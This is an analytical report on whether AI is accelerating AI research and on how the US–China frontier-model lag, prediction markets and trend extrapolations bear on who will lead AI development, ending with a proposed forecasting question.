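Including unreleased models raises the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models. With public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

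METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the cause is not faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

Anthropic was more cautious about its progress in public than in private. In August it announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures.

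The more serious doubt is whether the frontier as a whole sped up as Anthropic did. In early October 2025, Anthropic's best public model was 3.4 points behind OpenAI's on the ECI. From then until Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by 15.6 points and the best score from any developer rose by 12.2, so about a fifth of Anthropic's gain was catching up with OpenAI. That may partly explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when every developer is included. METR gives two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

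Progress can also nearly double in pace without automated research. Epoch AI found that growth on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, when AI could do much less of a researcher's job than it can now. Estimates of a speed-up also depend on when the analyst assumes it began. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's April figures implied a speed-up of 1.86 times if it began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with the next Opus model, released about ten weeks later.

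Later releases support METR, however. The public ECI record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, or about 28 points a year, double the long-run rate. Five months is a short period, and Epoch AI's change of method in November may account for about a point, but anyone can use and test these models.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

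1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. AI assistance speeds up only the methods, so they must improve two to three times as fast to double the whole.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, the speed of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the compute unchanged, doubling the speed takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.
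3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report from their internal models, but such reports are weak evidence. The gain needed to double progress is also very uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about 5-fold, while Anthropic once estimated it at about ten times the gain it was then observing, or around 40-fold.

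### Fewer months, more points

A faster frontier also changes what a lag in months means. The table multiplies two lags by two speeds, the ECI's long-run pace of 14 points a year and the 25 that scaling01 measured for Anthropic in July:

| Lag | At 14 points a year | At 25 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.8 points | 10.4 points |
| 7 months | 8.2 points | 14.6 points |

If Chinese labs cut their lag from seven months to five while the leaders sped up from 14 points a year to 25, the gap would shrink by two months but grow by about two points. China would be catching up if the gap were measured in time and falling behind if it were measured in points.

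Compounding doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag in months. Suppose a Chinese lab goes through the same stages as an American one, seven months later, and automates its research to the same degree at each stage. It stays seven months behind however fast both accelerate, while the gap in points keeps growing. The lag in months grows only if the follower goes through a stage more slowly than the leader did, for example because it has fewer chips.

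The lead in points is a better measure of what the leader can do that the follower can't, and the lead in months is a better measure of how long the leader keeps that advantage. A government worried about an opponent's hacking tools this year should look at the lead in points, while one that wants to know how long a safety agreement among American companies could hold without China needs the lead in months.

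### Chips, leaks and followers with agents of their own

Experiments still need computing power and time. Huxiu reports that between May and October, the amount of work that AI agents did for each OpenAI researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 working days per day. But the number of experiments per active experimenter was only 1.68 times the 2025 level. The two figures have different starting points, but chips, or people's ability to decide what to try, now seem to limit the research more than a shortage of labor.

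This limit slows the leaders down, but it probably hurts Chinese labs more. In Cotra's simple model, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute and equally good human researchers finds new methods about 38% as fast (√(1/7)). If AI agents did all the research, the labour would run on chips too, and the country would find new methods only a seventh, or about 14%, as fast as the leader. The model ignores copying, but it suggests that automation makes chips more important, because a lab can no longer make up for a lack of them with talented staff.

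Ideas leak, which makes it harder for a lead to grow. Anthropic defended its redactions in METR's assessment by saying they removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes rivals could use what it has learned. Secrecy may slow the leaks but probably won't stop them.

Followers can automate their research too. Kimi K3 is about as capable as the best American models were in early March, when Claude's share of the leading role at Anthropic had only begun to rise from under 1%. If capability alone decides how much research a lab can automate, Moonshot could begin the same rise a few months after Anthropic did. Moonshot may do better in some kinds of work, such as writing code for graphics chips, where K3 matched Fable 5.

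Diminishing returns are the hardest objection to assess. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outside readers cannot judge how strong that conclusion is.

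### Telling a compounding lead from a good autumn

Labs sometimes release several strong models close together and then release little for a while. If that is what happened this autumn, the ECI record should stay near 174 until the long-run trend of 14 points a year catches up, in about mid-April 2027. If the frontier instead keeps improving at its pace since June, the record will be about 186 by then. A score that high, without an unusual jump in training compute, would be strong evidence that research has sped up.

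Forecasters can check whether the lead over China is also growing in months by timing how long Chinese labs take to pass each American record. If they take six or seven months to pass each of the records set by Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, the countries are still moving at about the same speed, however large the gap in points. If each record takes longer to pass than the last, Chinese research is falling behind. Automation might not be the cause, though, because the new limits on renting chips and the defences against distillation would also slow Chinese labs.

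Comparing American labs with each other is cleaner because neither restriction applies to them. If one company's automated research had begun to compound on its own, that company would also be pulling away from its American rivals. In early December, Anthropic led the Intelligence Index with 65 points, and OpenAI and Google each had 62.

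## What do forecasts say about who will lead?

Most published forecasts have an American lab keeping first place, though they differ on which one. The target dates for several have passed, and whether those forecasts were correct often depended on which leaderboard the forecaster had named.

### A hit or a miss?

The State of AI Report, a yearly survey that the investor Nathan Benaich has published since 2018, predicted in 2025 that within a year "a Chinese lab overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard", and gave Arena and Artificial Analysis as examples. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 took first place in July on Arena's leaderboard for front-end programming, but acknowledges that Kimi K3 led on that one task and not overall.

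Benaich's team had earlier described a stricter test in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. The model had to lead a broad ranking and stay visible after routine updates, and "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". No Chinese model had done that, so by this test the prediction was a miss, which seems the fairer grade. Without the stricter test, the prediction was also rather easy to meet, since ByteDance had led Arena's text-to-video table two months before Kimi K3 came out.

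The State of AI Report (2026) gives its ten predictions from 2025 a score of 45%, counting a partial success as half a hit. If this prediction is counted as a miss, the score falls to 35%, below the lowest score for any earlier year, which was 44% for 2018. The grade is also generous compared with the report's grading a year earlier. It gave itself 5 out of 10 then, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, thought it could have claimed 7 or 8.

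An older prediction had a similar problem. In 2024 the report forecast that an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 would outperform it across a range of reasoning benchmarks, and it later counted the forecast as correct because of DeepSeek's R1. R1 beat o1 on three well-known tests, but by less than one percentage point on each (79.8% to 79.2% on a mathematics competition, for example). It scored 3 points lower than o1 on the broader ECI.

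### Betting on Arena

In June, prices on the betting website Polymarket implied about a 67% chance that Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of 2026, compared with 15% for Google, 11% for OpenAI, and about 1% each for DeepSeek and ByteDance. Each contract in the market, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, pays $1 if its company wins, so a price of 67 cents implies a probability of about 67%. These prices are weak evidence because total trading came to only $11,618.

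The winner is the company ranked first on Arena at the end of the year. Polymarket Explorer's copy of the rule adds that if the other tie-breaks don't settle a tie, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins. If Arena is offline, the market resolves after it comes back online. If Google keeps its November lead on Arena until 31 December, people who bet on Anthropic will lose their money even if Anthropic still leads the Intelligence Index and the ECI.

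The autumn prices show the same effect. On 13 October, traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to 商傳媒's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI was one point from first place on the Intelligence Index. Its low price reflected Arena voters' ratings of its models rather than their capability. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) had noted a few days earlier that Anthropic led the Index while Google led Arena.

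A question about which company leads Arena could have different answers on the same day, depending on whether style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting, is on or off. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* gives the rule for a 2025 market that used the table with style control off, while Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes one that used the table with it on.

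The odds also depend on the time limit, because a company is more likely to lead at some point than on one particular day. Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* pays out if a company ranks first, even in a tie, at any point by that date. In May, its prices implied a 15% chance for ByteDance, 11% for Z.ai, 10% for DeepSeek and 9% for Moonshot. These prices are weak evidence, since Polymarket also showed Alibaba at 9% when nobody had traded its contract.

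### A coding contract and a panel of eight

Kalshi, a rival exchange, has a market on coding. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), the winner is the company whose model has the highest Coding Average on LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Later corrections to the scores don't count. If a company without a contract wins, none of the nine contracts pays out.

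In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 85.99, and Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents. A panel that the article describes as eight experts was less confident in Anthropic. Its median forecast was 36.7% for OpenAI, 35.0% for Anthropic and 9.5% for companies without a contract. There were no bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, even though Kimi K3's launch six weeks earlier had supposedly closed the gap.

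Kimi K3 came ninth on this test with 81.45. Smaug-Agentic, a version of Kimi K3 that the American company Abacus.AI had fine-tuned, came fifth with 82.47. If Smaug-Agentic had finished first, an American company would have held the top spot with a model developed mostly by a Chinese lab. Every bet on a company to finish first would have lost, because Kalshi had no contract for Abacus.AI.

Expert surveys more often ask how fast AI will improve than who will lead, and their forecasts have a mixed record. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, to be 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half as much revenue as those companies did.

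### AI 2027's assumptions about the lag

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the next few years in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, leads. By mid-2026 in the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best lab is about six months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's American rivals are 3 to 9 months behind.

The forecast of a six-month Chinese lag was close to the average lag over the period between the launches of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The forecast that China would have 12% of the world's computing power also looks about right. If the United States has seven times as much as China, China can have at most an eighth of the world's total, or 12.5%.

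The scenario was less accurate about competition among American companies. In February 2026, AI Futures, the authors' organisation, estimated that the leading company was 0 to 2 months ahead of its closest American rivals. It also found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

*AI 2027* was also wrong about the Chinese government. In its scenario, Beijing starts merging the country's AI research in mid-2026, with almost half of China's AI computing power soon going to one group of labs. In reality, a dozen Chinese developers still compete with one another for chips as of December.

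In the *AI 2027* scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, China stays nearly level in 2027 by stealing the weights of the leading American model. The scenario's forecast that Chinese labs will keep up therefore depends on that theft.

### One author, two trend lines

Trend extrapolation means fitting a line to each side's past scores and extending both lines to see where they meet. With straight lines,

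years until overtaking = gap in points ÷ (follower's yearly gain − leader's yearly gain)

A follower that gains more slowly than the leader never overtakes it. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, Z.ai would eventually pass OpenAI but not Anthropic. If Z.ai were 7 points behind OpenAI, closing the gap at 1.9 points a year would take about 3.7 years. If Z.ai gained one more point a year, it would take about 2.4 years, so a small error in the estimated rates can move the date a lot.

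scaling01 fitted trends to both the Intelligence Index and the ECI, and they gave opposite answers about China:

| Trend in July 2026 | Forecast | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Index | China overtakes in late 2027 | Gap of 3 points in July, 18 in December, on different tests |
| Moonshot and Anthropic, Index | Moonshot overtakes in February 2027 | Anthropic 65, Moonshot 47 in December |
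| Google, Index | Behind Chinese models, with a poor trend | Google 62, best Chinese model 47 in December |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | China never overtakes | American record 174 in November, best Chinese score 157.3 in September |
| Chinese models, ECI | Reach Mythos Preview's level (161) by 7 March 2027 | 3.7 points short in September |

The ECI trends have been more accurate so far. Anthropic's trend implied a gain of about 10 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and the record rose by 11.5. The forecast for Google failed within three and a half months, when Google took first place on the Index. The forecasts for 2027 are not due yet, and the Index forecasts can't be scored cleanly because the tests changed in October. Still, the gap widened from 12 points to 18 on the new tests alone, whereas the Index trend implied that it would narrow.

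### Ceilings and small samples

Index scores can't go above 100, so the leaders' scores get closer together as they improve. Suppose one lab always stays one unit of capability ahead of another, and capability translates into scores along the curve that Epoch AI uses for tests. When the leader scores 50%, the follower scores 27%. After both have gained two units, they score 88% and 73%. The gap has shrunk from 23 points to 15, although the follower is still one unit behind. Extending that trend in a straight line would show the follower overtaking the leader after about two more gains of the same size.

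scaling01 tried to avoid this by fitting an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100. An average of many tests may not follow such a curve, though, because models can be close to the maximum on some tests and only beginning to improve on others. Undoing the compression mathematically didn't remove the pattern either. Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of progress than the American labs. scaling01 suggests several other causes, including distillation, training aimed at the skills that the Index tests, and the choice of the two fastest-growing Chinese labs for the comparison.

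The ECI has no maximum score, but its trends are calculated from few models. Excluding Mythos Preview lowers Anthropic's gain from 25 points a year to 18.1. Kimi K3's score has risen by 1.8 points since its preliminary result, which equals nearly seven weeks of progress at Moonshot's pace.

The score Moonshot has to match is also uncertain. scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview around 23 December, with a 90% range from 7 November to 22 February. But that range assumes Mythos Preview's score is exactly 161, while scaling01 estimates it at between 158 and 166. Moonshot would need about seven months to gain those 8 points, so the true range of dates is much wider.

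Short-range forecasts of a model's score can be quite accurate. Before Epoch AI had any results for Kimi K3, a commentator called Teortaxes correctly guessed that it would score 157 to 158 on the ECI. Guesses of 156 to 157 from scaling01 and 158 to 159 from readers were within a point. But these forecasters already knew how the model had done on other tests, whereas forecasting who will lead in a year means guessing about models that don't exist yet.

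### Does the lag grow or hold steady?

In one scenario for 2027, a few American labs extend their lead, and Chinese labs take longer to pass each new American record. This requires the chip controls and the defences against distillation to work, or automated research to compound faster in the United States. According to Ahmed, the main threats to China's progress are export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and the crackdown on distillation.

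The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is an early source for this view. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. The scorecard argues that this error matters for the essay's claims about geopolitics, because an American lead is worth less if anyone can download a model that is only slightly older.

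In a second scenario, Chinese labs stay about as far behind the frontier as they are now. This would require ideas to keep spreading and Chinese labs to have enough chips to use them. Epoch AI's data since 2023 supports this scenario, as do the *AI 2027* forecasts for dates that have already passed.

When a Chinese model first outscores OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro can help distinguish the two scenarios. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, scores 161.7 on the ECI. At the usual lag of seven months, a Chinese model should pass it by about 23 November. scaling01's trend for China doesn't reach even 161 until March 2027, ten and a half months after GPT-5.5 Pro's release. The lag is holding steady if one of this autumn's Chinese flagships scores above 161.7, and it has grown if no Chinese model does so before spring.

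American labs could also choose to slow down. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and that OpenAI has echoed Anthropic's call for a slower pace but made no specific commitments. A long pause by American labs alone would shrink Chinese developers' lag, whatever happens with chips.

### What would it take for a Chinese lab to lead?

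In a third scenario, a Chinese lab or several newcomers take the lead. To overtake the current leaders rather than just follow them quickly, a lab would need a method that richer rivals can't soon copy, far more chips, or the leaders to stop advancing.

The most concrete way for Chinese developers to catch up is to pool their chips. The summary of AI 2027 describes a single Chinese site with 10% of the world's AI computing power, about as much as one top American lab has. Pooling would remove one of Chinese developers' main disadvantages, but it would also end the competition among a dozen companies that Gul sees as China's strength. Stealing the leader's model weights would let a Chinese lab match the leader only until the leader's next model.

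Support for this scenario is thin. It comes mainly from scaling01's trend on the Intelligence Index, which scaling01 does not trust as a measure of general capability, and from the State of AI Report's estimate, made before its October grading, that Chinese labs were about one release cycle from first place. The clearest early sign would be a Chinese model that leads both Arena's overall table and the Intelligence Index and keeps both leads when the tests next change. Other signs would be an order from Beijing to give most new chips to one lab, or a confirmed theft of an American model. The State of AI Report forecasts that, by its 2027 edition, an AI-led cyberattack will steal a leading lab's complete weights.

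There is even less support for a takeover by newcomers. In June, Polymarket gave Microsoft, Amazon and Meta about 1% each, and Mistral less.

### A new leader within the West

A change of leader among Western labs is much more likely, because it keeps happening. In early 2025 the newsletter Why Try AI predicted that by the end of the year people would widely see Google, not OpenAI, as the dominant company in generative AI. Its *AI predictions 2025* later marked this as correct, though "widely see" is a vague standard. Google set an ECI record with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but OpenAI retook it in December.

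If AI Futures is right that the top American labs are at most two months apart, one good release can change the order, so first place could keep moving between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether or not the Chinese lag grows. It would be a bigger change if a fourth company, such as Meta or SpaceX, set a new overall record. Traders thought that unlikely in October. Meta's price on Polymarket rose only from about 1.5% to 3.5% after the company launched Muse Wonder.

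### A question that two forecasters could settle

A good forecasting question leaves nothing to argue about afterwards. For example:

*Will a lab based in China have the highest-scoring released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2027, by at least 2 points?*

- **Scores.** Use Epoch AI's central estimates on 31 March 2028, which allows three months for testing late releases.
- **Unreleased models.** Count a model only if the general public could buy access to it or download it by 31 December 2027. This excludes internal models and invitation-only previews from every country.
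- **Margin.** Compare the best Chinese model with the best model from anywhere else. A lead of less than 2 points counts as "no". Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the long-run pace, and close to the margin of error on a single score.
- **Revisions.** If Epoch AI changes its tests or method, use the scores for all models on the version in force on 31 March 2028. If it no longer publishes the index, the question is void.
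- **Fine-tuned models.** Credit the lab that pretrained the model, so a version of Kimi K3 from Abacus.AI would count as Moonshot's.

The ECI suits this question better than Arena, which rewards style, or the Intelligence Index, whose weights are hand-picked and change over time. Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end programming, but the question would not have resolved "yes" in July because the model was about 5 points below the American record on the ECI. The same question can measure change within the West if "a lab based in China" is replaced with "Meta" or "SpaceX".

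The question's main weakness is that it excludes unreleased models, so a Chinese lab could win while an American company had a better model in private. A second question a year later could address this by counting each model from the day its developer's staff could first use it. But this would work only if developers publish that date, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.
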